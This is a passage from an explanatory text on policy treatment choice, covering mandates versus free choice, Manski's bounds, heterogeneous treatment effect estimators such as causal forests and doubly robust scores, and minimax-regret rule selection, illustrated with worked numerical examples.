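When people choose correctly only 60% of the time, those who take the course lose $43 on average and those who don't would lose $150. The takers are still better suited to the course than the non-takers, which economists call positive selection on gains. But the agency should exclude the whole group, because even the takers lose on average. Evidence of positive selection is therefore not enough to justify letting people choose, which makes sense only if the takers gain on average and the non-takers would lose.

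Combining mandates and choice can beat either one alone. If people in both groups choose correctly 80% of the time, the agency's main options compare as follows:

| Policy | Net gain per applicant |
|---|---|
| Train everyone | $100 |
| Train A, exclude B | $160 |
| Let everyone choose | $164 |
| Train A, let B choose | $184 |

Letting everyone choose does slightly better than the best pair of mandates, but it loses $50 per member of group A, where compulsory training works better. The mixed policy avoids that loss and keeps the gain in group B.

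Researchers can also use the two equations in reverse, to estimate the average effect among people who would take the treatment and among those who would decline it. To do this, they assign people at random to treatment, no treatment or a free choice. The average effect among takers is mean welfare in the choice group minus mean welfare in the untreated group, divided by the share of the choice group who took the treatment. In group B this is $40 / 0.4 = $100. The average effect among non-takers is mean welfare in the treated group minus mean welfare in the choice group, divided by the share who declined, which gives (−$100 − $40) / 0.6 = −$233. Researchers don't need to ask people in the two compulsory groups what they would have chosen.

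Free choice can fail even when the treatment is good. *Who Chooses and Who Benefits?* (Campos, Bruhn and colleagues, 2026) studies a system of public schools that families have to apply to. The schools produce meaningful gains, but applying is burdensome, and the students who opt in tend to benefit less than those who don't (negative selection on gains). In simulations, changing the rules of participation raised achievement across the district the most, while better information or cheaper travel had limited effects. These results come from a structural model of applications, enrolment and achievement, so they depend on its assumptions about how families would respond.

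### If choosing changes the outcome

The division into takers and non-takers relies on the assumption, which may be false, that it makes no difference who chooses the treatment. DiTraglia and colleagues give the example of drug rehabilitation, where a person who would have signed up voluntarily may respond differently if a court orders it. An applicant who chose a training course might likewise work harder at it than one the agency sent.

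Comparing three conditional means does not require this assumption. The mean for the choice option comes from people who had the choice, so it already includes any effect of choosing. Likewise, the mean for compulsory treatment includes the effect of any resentment that compulsion causes.

Suppose group B's members choose correctly 60% of the time, and that each taker gains an extra $60 by putting in more effort because they chose the course themselves. About 47% of the group are takers, so the extra effort adds $28 per member. Letting members choose now yields a gain of $8 per member instead of a loss of $20, which is better than excluding the group. An agency that looked only at how takers respond to compulsory training would see an average loss of $43 and wrongly exclude them.

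If researchers applied the division formula to data from this group, they would get an average effect of about $17 among takers. That figure mixes the effect of training with the effect of having chosen it. It still leads to the right decision between choice and exclusion, because it has the same sign as the difference in means. But researchers would be wrong to conclude from it that these people gain from training when the agency assigns it.

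Researchers can test the assumption. Takers are a subset of everyone, so if 10% of the people in the choice group take the course and then earn between $20,000 and $21,000, at least 10% of those in the compulsory group should earn an amount in that range too. A clear shortfall would refute the assumption. Passing the test doesn't prove it, since choosing could still change outcomes without producing a shortfall in any earnings range.

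Even without the assumption, the three means apply only to the kind of choice that people in the data had. An offer that requires a letter to the agency will attract different takers from one that requires a click, so the planner can't use the mean from one for the other.

### The case for choice and Manski's warning

Private information is only one argument for letting people choose. According to Manski and Sheshinski, economists largely agreed for about two centuries with John Stuart Mill, who held in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. Mill wrote that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". On this view, the agency may not force anyone onto a course because it would raise their earnings, even if its predictions are excellent. The view does not rule out refusing to pay for a place on a course, since other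 people bear that cost.

In the early 2000s, behavioural economists began to argue that governments should protect people from their own mistakes. Some proposed removing bad options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein preferred "nudges", which make one option more prominent and leave the others available. In 2003 Colin Camerer and colleagues recommended rules that greatly help people who make errors and do little or no harm to those who don't. Automatic enrolment in group A would fit this description, because it gives inattentive people a course that benefits most of them, and the attentive 10% who would lose from it can leave.

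In *Public Policy in an Uncertain World* (2013), which Ida and colleagues quote, Charles Manski advises readers to be "skeptical of broad assertions that individuals are better informed than planners". People may know things that a planner doesn't and still predict badly or misjudge their options. But Manski adds that this scepticism does not imply that planning is more effective, and that which works better depends on the particular problem.

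The planner's own ignorance strengthens this warning. To decide between a mandate and choice, the planner has to know how often people in each group err and how much harm those errors do. Manski and Sheshinski think planners rarely know this, and they criticize economists for making convenient assumptions instead. When there are more than two options, the planner can also remove some of them. In one of their numerical examples, the best list of options does not always grow longer as people get better at choosing.

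### What the results of two mandates reveal about choice

An ordinary randomized trial compares two mandates, because the researchers decide who gets the treatment. *The Mixing Problem in Program Evaluation* (Manski, 1993) uses the Perry Preschool Project to illustrate how much a planner can infer from such a trial about what would happen if people chose for themselves. The graduation rates in that project were 67% with the preschool and 49% without it.

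Suppose parents now decide whether their child attends. At best, every child who could graduate under either arrangement does so. At worst, every family makes the wrong choice, and the only graduates are children who would have graduated either way. The two rates add up to 116%, so at least 16% of the children must belong to this group. The graduation rate under free choice is therefore between 16% and 100%.

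For any outcome that is either a success or a failure, let C be the sum of the success rates under the two mandates. The success rate under free choice then lies between

max(0, C − 1) and min(C, 1).

The bounds are tightest when both mandates nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. With success rates of 95% and 90%, free choice would succeed at least 85% of the time. When C, the sum of the two rates, equals 1, free choice could have any success rate from 0% to 100%.

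The graduation rate under free choice in the Perry example is uncertain because we don't know how preschool would affect each child or which children their parents would enroll. The rate can reach 100% only if a third of the children would graduate without preschool but not with it, which seems unlikely. If preschool harms nobody's chances, 49% of the children graduate either way and another 18% only if they attend. Free choice would then produce a rate between 49% and 67%, the rate if everyone were enrolled.

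Assuming that parents are at least as likely to pick the better of two options as the worse one raises the lower end of the range. Manski and Sheshinski show that, under this assumption, letting people choose does at least as well as assigning the options by coin toss. For Perry, that means a rate of at least 58%, halfway between the rates under the two mandates.

The assumption about how well parents choose can change a planner's decision even when the trial results are the same. Suppose a planner must either enrol every child or let parents choose, and wants to keep the worst-case regret small. Without the assumption, enrolling everyone could do up to 33 percentage points worse than free choice, while free choice could do up to 51 points worse than enrolling everyone, so the planner should enrol everyone. With the assumption, free choice can do at most 9 points worse than enrolling everyone,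 so the planner should let parents choose.

### When people already choose

In other cases, people have been choosing for themselves for years, so the planner knows the average result of choice, but nobody has tried a mandate. If unconfoundedness fails, the planner cannot tell from the data exactly what requiring or forbidding treatment would do.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, derive a three-way rule for this situation. The planner first sets a limit, Λ, on how far hidden characteristics can shift a person's odds of taking the treatment. A value of 1 means unconfoundedness holds, and a value of 2 means hidden characteristics can at most double or halve the odds. This limit bounds mean welfare under each mandate. For each group, the planner then picks the option whose lowest possible mean welfare is highest.

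Free choice has an advantage over compulsory treatment and exclusion because the planner knows its mean outcome. The planner makes treatment compulsory only if non-takers would gain on average even in the worst case that the bounds allow, and excludes a group from treatment only if takers lose on average even in the best case. If neither condition holds, the planner lets people choose. A larger Λ widens the bounds, so the planner leaves the choice to more groups.

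Jin and colleagues' rule places the burden of proof on the mandate, so it can be extremely cautious. Suppose that half of a group currently enrols in training and that the group's mean welfare contribution is $10,000. The bounds imply that the mean would be between $9,800 and $11,000 if everyone had to enrol. The rule leaves the group alone because compulsory training might lower the mean by up to $200. A planner who had only these two options and minimized worst-case regret would make training compulsory, because leaving people to choose might forgo up to $1,000.

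## Estimating how effects vary with covariates

The oracle's rule uses each group's conditional effect, τ(x), which a real planner has to estimate from data. The usual estimators all assume unconfoundedness and overlap, which a randomized trial guarantees. They differ mainly in how they combine information from people with similar but not identical covariates.

### Differences in means within cells

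The simplest estimator sorts the people in a trial into cells whose members have identical covariates. In each cell, it subtracts the mean outcome of the untreated from the mean outcome of the treated. The online tutorial *HTE I* applies this method to an experiment from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Respondents said whether the government spends too much on "welfare" or on "assistance to the poor", with the wording chosen at random. The wording changed the share answering "too much" by 38 percentage points in one political group and by 26 in the other.

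That comparison has thousands of people in each cell, but most trials are much smaller. Suppose 2,000 applicants take part in a training trial, half of them get a place, and the agency divides them into 20 equal cells. Each cell then has 50 trained and 50 untrained people. If earnings within a cell have a standard deviation of $10,000, the standard error of each cell's estimated effect is

√(10,000² / 50 + 10,000² / 50) = $2,000.

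Even if training adds $1,000 to everyone's earnings, about six of the 20 cells will show a loss by chance, and the largest estimated gain will typically be nearly $5,000. An agency that trusted these estimates would turn away almost a third of its applicants, even though training would have raised their earnings.

Adding covariates makes the cells even smaller. Eight yes-or-no covariates create 256 cells. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) tabulates cells of this kind for a simulation study, and several are empty. In another cell, which contains eight people, all six unexposed people had the outcome and neither of the two exposed people did, so the estimated effect is −1, the largest possible decrease.

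### Separate regressions

With regression, the agency can use data on similar people in other cells to estimate the effect in a small cell. It fits one model that predicts the welfare contribution of trained people, m₁(x), and another for untrained people, m₀(x). Its estimate of the conditional effect is m₁(x) − m₀(x). Researchers call this a T-learner, for "two", and either model can be anything from a linear regression to a neural network.

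The two models may each predict outcomes fairly well while the difference between them predicts effects badly. Suppose that untrained people earn $8,000 at age 20, $14,000 at 40 and $8,000 at 60, and that training adds exactly $1,000 at every age. The data contain many untrained people, so the algorithm estimates their curve accurately. They contain few trained people, so it smooths heavily and predicts the trained group's average, $11,000, at every age. The estimated effects are gains of $3,000 at ages 20 and 60 and a loss of $3,000 at 40. They vary only because the algorithm smooths one curve more than the other.

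A single regression that includes training as one more covariate tends to err in the other direction, pulling the estimated effects towards zero. The online textbook chapter *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Machine Learning* explains that the algorithm may almost ignore training if training predicts earnings weakly compared with other covariates.

### The doubly robust score

A better approach corrects the regressions with the errors they make. Let D equal 1 for a person who received training and 0 for one who did not. Let W be the person's observed welfare contribution and e(x) the estimated propensity score. The doubly robust score is

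Γ = m₁(x) − m₀(x) + D (W − m₁(x)) / e(x) − (1 − D) (W − m₀(x)) / (1 − e(x)).

The first two terms give the effect that the regressions predict. The third applies only to trained people and adds the gap between their actual and predicted outcomes. The fourth subtracts the same gap for untrained people, because the effect is the outcome with training minus the outcome without it. Dividing each gap by the probability of the treatment the person received gives it extra weight, to account for similar people who received the other treatment.

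Take a trained applicant whose earnings net of the cost of the course are $15,000. The models predict $12,000 for people like her with training and $11,000 without it, and a quarter of such people received training. Her score is

$12,000 − $11,000 + ($15,000 − $12,000) / 0.25 = $13,000.

She earned $3,000 more than predicted. The score multiplies this difference by four because she represents herself and three similar people who were not trained. An untrained applicant with the same covariates who earned $10,400 would have a score of $1,000 + $600 / 0.75 = $1,800.

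Neither figure is a sensible estimate of the effect on that person. The applicant's $15,000 may be due to luck or to a trait not included in x. Scores are useful because their mean among people with the same covariates estimates τ(x), even if one of the two kinds of model is wrong.

Suppose that people like her would actually average $13,000 with training and $11,000 without it. The true effect is $2,000, and the model for trained people predicts $1,000 too little.

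- If the propensity score is right, the quarter who trained have an average surprise of $1,000. Their correction adds 0.25 × $1,000 / 0.25 = $1,000 to the group's mean score, which brings it to $2,000.
- If the outcome models are right instead, surprises average zero, so dividing them by the wrong propensity does no harm.
- If the outcome model is $1,000 too low and the agency also puts the propensity at 0.2, the correction adds 0.25 × $1,000 / 0.2 = $1,250. The mean score is $2,250.

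In the last case, the remaining error is the product of the two mistakes, 25% of $1,000, so two mediocre models can together give a good estimate. But very small propensities can make the estimate unreliable. If only one person in a hundred like her received training, the $3,000 by which her outcome exceeded the prediction would add $300,000 to her score, and a few such people could dominate the average.

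In a trial the researchers know the propensity score, so poor outcome models make the estimates noisier but don't bias them. Outside a trial they have to estimate both the propensity score and the outcome models, and the estimates still rely on unconfoundedness.

Analysts usually use cross-fitting, in which they divide the data into, say, five parts and compute the scores in each part with models fitted to the other four. Otherwise a flexible model may fit a person's own outcome too closely, which makes the surprise too small and weakens the correction.

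### From scores to conditional effects

Once everyone has a score, estimating effects becomes an ordinary prediction problem. Averaging the scores within a group estimates that group's effect. In the survey experiment, the largest gap between any political group and the reference group was 19 percentage points in the raw means and 21 in the doubly robust scores. Similar figures are expected because randomization had already removed the bias that the scores correct for.

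The agency can also regress the scores on covariates. A coefficient of −$100 on age would mean the gain from training falls by about $100 with each year of age. A straight line is easy to explain and has familiar standard errors, but it would miss an effect that is largest in middle age. Regressing the scores with a flexible algorithm, a method researchers call the DR-learner, can find such patterns, but its estimates are noisier.

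### Causal forests

A causal tree looks for groups with different effects by repeatedly cutting the data in two. For each possible cut, the algorithm estimates the effect on either side. One common criterion picks the cut with the largest value of

(share on the left) × (share on the right) × (difference in effects)².

Suppose that a cut at age 30 divides the applicants into halves with effects of $2,000 and $0. A cut by schooling separates a tenth of them, with an effect of $3,700, from the rest, with an effect of $700. Multiplying the two groups' shares by the squared difference in their effects gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 2,000² = 1,000,000 for the age cut and 0.1 × 0.9 × 3,000² = 810,000 for the schooling cut. The tree cuts by age because that cut explains more of the variation in effects, even though the schooling cut gives a larger difference between groups. It then repeats the search within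 each half.

This search tends to find cells whose estimated effects are large by chance. In the example with 20 cells, the highest estimate was a gain of nearly $5,000, although everyone gained $1,000. Picking that cell and reporting its estimate from the same data exaggerates the effect. An honest tree avoids this by choosing the cuts with one part of the sample and estimating the effects with another. The people in the second part had no influence on the cuts, so their estimated average gain in the chosen cell is $1,000, give or take sampling error. However, splitting the sample leaves less data for each task.

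A single tree is also unstable, since a slightly different sample may produce quite different cuts. A causal forest grows hundreds or thousands of trees on random subsamples. To estimate the effect for an applicant, it weights other people by how often they land in the same final group as the applicant, then compares treated and untreated people using those weights. Implementations usually first subtract each person's predicted outcome from their actual outcome, and their propensity from their treatment indicator, so that the cuts respond to differences in effects rather than in earnings.

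*HTE I* warns against assuming that the variables a tree cuts by cause the treatment effect to vary. If age and past earnings are correlated, a tree may cut by age when the effect actually depends on past earnings. This is harmless for assigning treatment as long as the two stay correlated, but it becomes a problem when the agency applies the rule to a population where they are not.

### Checking whether the variation is real

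All these methods produce estimates that vary, even when the effects do not. In *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning*, Alam, Kundu and Linero (2025) applied several reasonable methods to one dataset and found very different amounts of variation. They recommend looking for a few coarse subgroups instead of estimating a separate effect for each person.

Alam and colleagues show that searching for subgroups whose effects differ most from the average, measured by the expected squared difference, favours groups about which little is known. A group whose effect is equally likely to be $2,000 above or below the average scores highly, even though there is no more reason to treat it differently than a group whose effect certainly equals the average, which scores zero. They propose subtracting a penalty for how badly the estimates would do in a follow-up study.

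The number of covariates also limits how quickly any algorithm can learn the effect function. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2017) cites the classic result that if the function has p bounded derivatives and depends on d covariates, the worst-case error cannot shrink faster than N^(−p/(2p+d)) as the sample size N grows. At that rate, with two derivatives, halving the error takes about six times as much data with one covariate and 128 times as much with ten. Real effect functions may be much simpler than the worst case, but an analyst can't verify this in advance.

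Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore ask an easier question, which is whether an algorithm's predictions contain any information about effects. Their method, which appeared in *Econometrica* as *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2025), works with any algorithm:

1. Split the trial at random into two halves.
2. Train the algorithm on one half to predict each person's effect, S(x).
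3. In the other half, rank people by S(x), divide them into five groups and estimate the actual average effect in each.
4. Repeat with many random splits and report the medians, so that no single lucky split decides the result.

They also estimate how strongly actual effects rise with predicted ones. The slope is

β = Cov(τ(x), S(x)) / Var(S(x)).

A slope of 1 means that when two people's predicted effects differ by $1,000, their actual effects differ by $1,000 on average. A slope of 0.25 means that the predictions exaggerate such differences fourfold, and a slope of zero means that they don't help identify who has the larger effect.

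The held-out half is essential. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Machine Learning* instead sorts people by a forest's predictions and then averages the same scores that trained the forest. People whose scores are high by chance end up in the top group, so this check would tend to show variation even if everyone had the same effect.

Imai and Li (2025), in their *Comment on "Generic machine learning inference on heterogeneous treatment effects"*, found that the method's confidence intervals were too wide. In simulated trials with 100, 500 and 2,500 people, its 95% intervals contained the true group effects nearly 100% of the time. Intervals this wide lead planners to miss real variation. Imai and Li's alternative divides the data only once and uses each part in turn for checking. It took about one fortieth of the computing time, and its intervals were generally shorter except when the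 original method also modelled outcomes without treatment.

A related measure does away with the five groups. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) considers treating people in order of any priority score. For each share u of the population, the targeting operator characteristic is the average effect among the top u minus the average effect among everyone. The rank-weighted average treatment effect, or RATE, is a weighted average of this curve. Suppose the five groups have actual effects of $3,000, $2,000, $1,000, $0 and −$1,000:

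| Share treated, highest priority first | Average effect among them | Height of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| 40% | $2,500 | $1,500 |
| 60% | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 80% | $1,500 | $500 |
| 100% | $1,000 | $0 |

If the ranking were unrelated to treatment effects, the curve would be flat at zero. When RATE weights all treated shares equally, it is the area under the curve. The older Qini coefficient multiplies each height by the share treated, so it gives more weight to programmes that reach many people. The priority score need not be a predicted effect, so a planner can use RATE to compare targeting by predicted effect with targeting by need.

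RATE measures only the ranking. If every effect in the table were $2,000 higher, the curve would not change, but all five groups would gain from training. An agency with enough places should then train everyone, whereas with the original effects it should exclude the bottom fifth.

### Vaccination in Haryana

Chernozhukov and colleagues applied their method to an experiment in Haryana, a state in northern India with low immunization rates. Researchers working with the state government had tested many combinations of incentives, reminders and information. The most effective package gave parents mobile phone credit that rose with each vaccination, sent them reminders, and spread news of immunization camps through villagers who were good at passing on information. It was also the most expensive, so the government wanted to know where to use it first.

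The analysis compared 25 villages that received the package with 78 that received none of its components. The outcome was the number of children who completed their vaccinations each month, which averaged 9.1 with the package and 6.6 without it. In the paper's 2019 draft, the estimated effect varied widely across villages. With the algorithm that performed best, the package raised the monthly number by about 12 children in the most affected fifth of villages and lowered it by about 8 in the least affected fifth. With a neural network, the gain was about 9 and the loss about 6. The slopes were 1.09 and 0.92, so the predictions had roughly the right spread.

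Villages with low immunization before the experiment gained the most, so the government's wish to start there fitted the goal of vaccinating as many children as possible. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest that in the other villages, small payments and social pressure may have weakened parents' own motivation, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

The size of the loss is somewhat doubtful. The average village without the package vaccinated fewer than eight children a month in total, so a loss of eight is possible only in villages with unusually high numbers of vaccinations. Each half of the data also contains only about a dozen treated villages, so each fifth has two or three. The evidence that low-coverage villages gain more seems stronger than the evidence that the package does harm elsewhere.

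A second application, to microcredit in Morocco, covered 5,551 households in 162 villages and was less encouraging. Access to loans affected some households' profits more than others', but the slope was only 0.24 with the same algorithm as in Haryana. The pair of neighbouring villages a household lived in explained nearly all of the difference between the most and least affected households, much more than the household's own characteristics did. A lender could use these estimates to choose villages, but would struggle to choose borrowers within a village.

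### Comparing estimators when the truth is known

Held-out data can show whether one estimator ranks people better than another, but not how far each person's estimate is from the true effect. To measure that error, researchers simulate data in which they set the effects themselves.

Recent comparisons include a new kind of estimator, a model pretrained on a huge number of simulated datasets whose true effects are known. It takes a new dataset as input and returns estimates without further training. Older methods need retraining for every dataset, as *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out.

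Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, tested three pretrained models against carefully tuned older estimators. They used the covariates of men from the National Supported Work programme and the two national surveys, with outcomes from a simulator fitted to the real data. Averages over ten simulated versions gave these root-mean-square errors in the men's estimated effects:

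| Estimator | Error, larger survey | Error, smaller survey | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN (pretrained) | $8,970 | $14,000 | 18 seconds |
| Separate regressions | $9,040 | $13,650 | 30 minutes |
| Do-PFN (pretrained) | $11,960 | $20,200 | 2 minutes |
| CausalFM (pretrained) | $12,340 | $22,270 | 31 seconds |
| Single regression | $12,450 | $20,610 | 15 minutes |
| Doubly robust scores with a causal forest | $13,450 | $24,090 | 30 minutes |

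The best pretrained model matched the best older estimator in about a hundredth of the time. The other two recovered only a small fraction of even the average effect. Every error in the table is more than half the average 1975 earnings of the men in that survey, so such estimates are too inaccurate to use for assigning individuals to training.

Doubly robust scores ranked last despite their theoretical advantages. Poor overlap in these data is a likely reason. Many propensity scores are close to zero, and dividing by them makes a few prediction errors huge. This problem would not arise in a trial that gave each person a one-half chance of treatment.

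The ranking also depends on how the researchers simulated outcomes. They made outcomes depend only on observed covariates, so unconfoundedness held by construction. CausalPFN had been trained only on datasets with that property, while Do-PFN's training data also included hidden confounding. Stith and colleagues give this as one reason for CausalPFN's lead. Another method might have ranked first if unobserved motivation had affected both enrolment and earnings in the simulation.

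Simulations cannot show how much effects vary in the real world, or whether they follow a simple pattern. A simulation in which the effect jumps at age 30 will favour tree-based methods, and one in which it rises steadily with age will favour linear models. The size of the error in estimated effects is also an imperfect measure of how good the resulting decisions are. As with applicants' own mistaken beliefs, a large error does no harm if it leaves the choice unchanged, and a small one can reverse the choice.

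### Better measurement or more people

All these estimators take the covariates as given. A planner who is still designing a study can spend money on measuring people better, which turns some of their private information into a covariate, or on a larger sample.

Opocher (2026), in *Better Measurement or Larger Samples?*, models this choice. Effects depend on the covariates x and on a hidden trait A, such as business skill. The planner can observe only a noisy measure, Â = A + error. Given x, the error must be unrelated to the true trait, which rules out a questionnaire on which the least skilled exaggerate most. Opocher compares each rule with that of an oracle who sees A itself, and derives limits on the worst-case loss of welfare. Apart from constants, they are

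- without the measure: √(v/n) + σ
- with the measure: √(v′/n) + ρ

Here n is the sample size. The complexity of the rules the planner considers is v without the measure and v′ with it. σ reflects how much effects vary with the trait among people with the same x, and ρ reflects the typical measurement error. The formula for the case without the measure also assumes that the planner's rules include the best one that uses x alone.

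A larger sample shrinks only the square-root terms. At any sample size, the planner still loses σ by ignoring the trait and ρ by using a bad measure of it. Measuring is worthwhile when the trait matters enough to outweigh both the measurement error and the difficulty of learning a more complex rule. Halving the random part of the measurement error takes four times as many measurements, just as halving the square-root terms takes four times as many people. But repetition can't remove a bias that all the measurements share.

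Opocher applies the model to an experiment by Reshmaan Hussam, Natalia Rigol and Benjamin Roth with 1,345 small-business owners in Amravati, India. Owners ranked their neighbours' business prospects, and a random third of the owners then received a grant of about $100. Opocher compared a rule with cut-offs for age and education to one that added a cut-off for the neighbours' ranking. Across 2,000 random splits of the data, adding the ranking raised average profits by 3%, and the chance that the rule would do worse than giving no grants fell from 22% to 14%. Adding only a single neighbour's ranking raised average profits by just 1%.

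The best design depended on the budget. Opocher assumed that adding a person to the study cost three times as much as adding one ranking. With the smallest budget, two rankings each for 480 people beat no rankings for 794 people by 2%. With larger budgets, four rankings each worked best, and the advantage grew to about 4%. That growth is hard to interpret because only about 794 people were available for learning the rule. The design without rankings already included all of them at the smallest budget, so extra money could not improve it. The comparison at the smallest budget is fairer, and there the rankings more than made up for a sample about 40% smaller.

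## Statistical theory: choosing a rule from a limited sample

An agency that works from a trial has only estimates of the conditional effects, and some of them will have the wrong sign. Regret measures what the resulting mistakes cost. Let d* be the best rule and d̂ the rule that the agency derives from its data. A different sample would have produced a different d̂, so regret averages over all the samples the agency might have drawn:

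regret = V(d*) − E[V(d̂)].

### One cell at a time

In 2004 Manski studied the conditional empirical success rule, the simplest way to turn a trial into a treatment rule. It gives each cell the treatment with the higher mean outcome among the trial participants in that cell.

In a hypothetical cell, training actually lowers welfare by $100 per member, net of its cost. Outcomes have a standard deviation of $1,000, and the trial has 100 of the cell's members in each arm. The standard error of the estimated effect is about $141, so the estimate is positive in about 24% of samples, and the agency then trains the cell by mistake. Regret is 24% of $100, or $24 per member. With only 50 people per arm, the agency errs 31% of the time and regret is $31.

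With 100 people per arm, regret depends on the true effect as follows:

| True effect | Chance of a wrong choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| −$10 | 47% | $5 |
| −$50 | 36% | $18 |
| −$100 | 24% | $24 |
| −$200 | 8% | $16 |
| −$300 | 2% | $5 |

The agency often chooses wrongly when the effect is close to zero, but it loses little by doing so, and it rarely chooses wrongly when the effect is large. Regret is largest, at 0.17 times the standard error, when the effect is about $106 in either direction. A planner who has no idea of the true effect can still use this maximum to compare methods. Under minimax regret, the planner chooses the method with the smallest maximum regret across all the populations they consider possible.

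A planner could instead choose the rule with the highest worst-case welfare, a criterion called maximin. But training no one guarantees the status quo, while any rule that sometimes trains people does worse if training is harmful. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove for a large class of problems that a maximin planner can do no better than ignore the data.

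Requiring a statistically significant gain is a milder form of the same caution. Under a one-sided test at the 5% level, the agency would train the cell only if the estimate exceeded $233. If training really raised welfare by $100, the agency would miss this gain 83% of the time, for a regret of $83. In 2012, Aleksey Tetenov worked out what preferences would justify such a test. According to Opocher's review of the field, the planner would have to weight regret from adopting a bad treatment about 102 times as heavily as regret from rejecting a good one. At the 1% level, the figure is about 970.

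Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, derived exact minimax-regret rules and found that choosing the option with the higher sample mean often comes close to them, though not always in small samples. When outcomes are successes or failures and a coin toss assigns each participant, the exact rule adds the number of successes with treatment to the number of failures without it, and chooses treatment if the total is more than half the sample. Suppose 26 of 40 treated people succeed (65%) and 38 of 60 untreated people do (63%). The treated have the higher mean, but the total is only 26 + 22 = 48 out of 100, so the exact rule is not to treat.

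### Finer groups or larger ones

Suppose the agency learns a trait that divides the cell into equal halves, each with 50 people per arm. If it uses the trait, it can treat the halves differently, but the standard error in each half rises to $200. The expected gain per member, compared with training nobody, depends on how much the halves differ:

| True effects in the two halves | One decision for the cell | A decision for each half |
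|---|---|---|
| +$50 and −$250 | −$24 | +$2 |
| −$80 and −$120 | −$24 | −$30 |

In the first case the trait is worth using. In the second, the agency should train neither half, and looking at them separately only gives it more chances to make a mistake.

Manski's bound on regret has a term for each side of this trade-off. Let M be the distance between the lowest and highest possible outcomes. An agency that treats the two halves alike may face a population in which training adds M for one half and takes away M for the other. It then loses M/2 per person however large the trial. An agency that uses the trait avoids this loss but suffers from sampling error, which costs at most about

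0.30 × M × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of trained and untrained people in each half. With one person in each arm of each half this is 0.43M, already below M/2. By this criterion, the agency should use the trait even if its trial has only four participants. A rare trait requires more data because ignoring it affects fewer people. If 5% of the population has the trait, 74 people in each arm of each group are enough to guarantee that using it is better.

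Manski concluded that researchers are usually too conservative about using covariates. But the result depends on a population in which training helps one half as much as possible and harms the other half as much as possible. Few planners would consider that likely, and in the less extreme example above, using the trait made things worse.

Stoye's exact results show that pooling data from different groups is never optimal if the planner assumes nothing about how similar the groups are. With a continuous covariate such as exact income, no two people share the same value, so one person's outcome in the trial provides no information about anyone else. The minimax-regret rule is then to ignore the trial and toss a coin for every applicant.

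Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, calls this result "pathological" and assumes instead that a covariate can change outcomes only by a limited amount. If that amount is small enough, the planner should ignore the covariate completely. Whether to use a covariate therefore depends on both the sample size and how far the planner thinks the groups could differ.

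As a compromise, Takuya Ishihara and Daisuke Kurisu proposed in 2025 to average each group's own estimate with the pooled one, a technique called shrinkage. If one half of the cell has an estimated gain of $60 and the whole cell has an estimated loss of $100, equal weights give an estimated loss of $20, so the agency does not train that half. Ishihara and Kurisu choose the weights to keep a bound on worst-case regret low. Opocher reports that this can beat both full pooling and separate decisions when the groups differ moderately.

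### Searching for the rule directly

Empirical welfare maximization skips the estimates for individual cells. The planner lists the rules it would be willing to use, estimates average welfare under each, and picks the highest. Kitagawa and Tetenov estimate the welfare of a rule d by

V̂(d) = (1/n) Σ [ d(xᵢ) Dᵢ Wᵢ / e(xᵢ) + (1 − d(xᵢ)) (1 − Dᵢ) Wᵢ / (1 − e(xᵢ)) ].

A participant counts only if they received the treatment that d would have given them. The weights work as they do in the doubly robust score. Suppose two thirds of participants were trained and the rule is to train everyone under 30. A trained 25-year-old with $12,000 counts as $18,000, and an untrained 25-year-old counts as zero. An untrained 50-year-old with $10,000 counts as $30,000.

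The search will fit noise unless the policy class is limited. In a trial that assigns training with probability one half and records so many covariates that no two participants share the same values, some rule assigns every participant the treatment they actually received. The welfare estimate for that rule counts everyone at double weight, so it equals twice the average outcome even if training has no effect.

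A related problem is that adding $10,000 to everyone's outcome can change which rule is chosen, because the increase favours rules that happen to assign more participants the treatment they actually received. Kitagawa and Tetenov suggest subtracting the sample mean from all outcomes before choosing a rule.

The flexibility of a policy class matters more than its size. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures flexibility as the largest number of people, v, whom the class can split into treated and untreated in every possible way. The class "train everyone below some age" has v = 1 because it can train or exclude any one person but, given a 25-year-old and a 40-year-old, can't train only the older one. If the planner may also choose "above some age", v rises to 2. Rules that compare a weighted sum of k covariates with a cut-off have v = k + 1. If the covariates define a fixed number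 of cells and the planner can decide separately whether to treat each cell, v is the number of cells.

**The guarantee.** Let κ be a lower limit on the probability of each treatment in the data. Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that regret is at most

C × (M / κ) × √(v / n)

in every population that meets their conditions, where C is a constant. To halve this bound, the planner needs four times as many people or a class with a quarter of the complexity.

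If every rule's estimated welfare is within $50 of the truth, the rule with the highest estimate can be at most $100 worse than the best rule, because its estimate can be $50 too high and the best rule's $50 too low. The remaining step in the argument is to bound the largest error across the whole class of rules, which grows with v.

No other method can improve on this rate in all populations, because for any method some population produces a regret of at least about 0.03 × M × √(v/n), provided n is at least 16v. With outcomes that range over $60,000, a rule that weighs two covariates, and 1,200 participants assigned to treatment at even odds, this lower limit is $89 per person. The upper limit is C times $6,000. The theorem therefore describes how fast regret falls as the sample grows, but is of little use for predicting regret in dollars.

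This guarantee is consistent with Stoye's coin toss because the two results measure regret against different rules. Stoye compares the planner with an oracle who can use any rule, however irregular. Kitagawa and Tetenov compare the planner with the best rule in the policy class, so they don't count any welfare lost because the class is too simple. Opocher suggests asking what the planner would do with unlimited data. Regret within the class is the right measure if the law would still allow only simple rules, but it understates the loss if the planner would then use a more complex rule.

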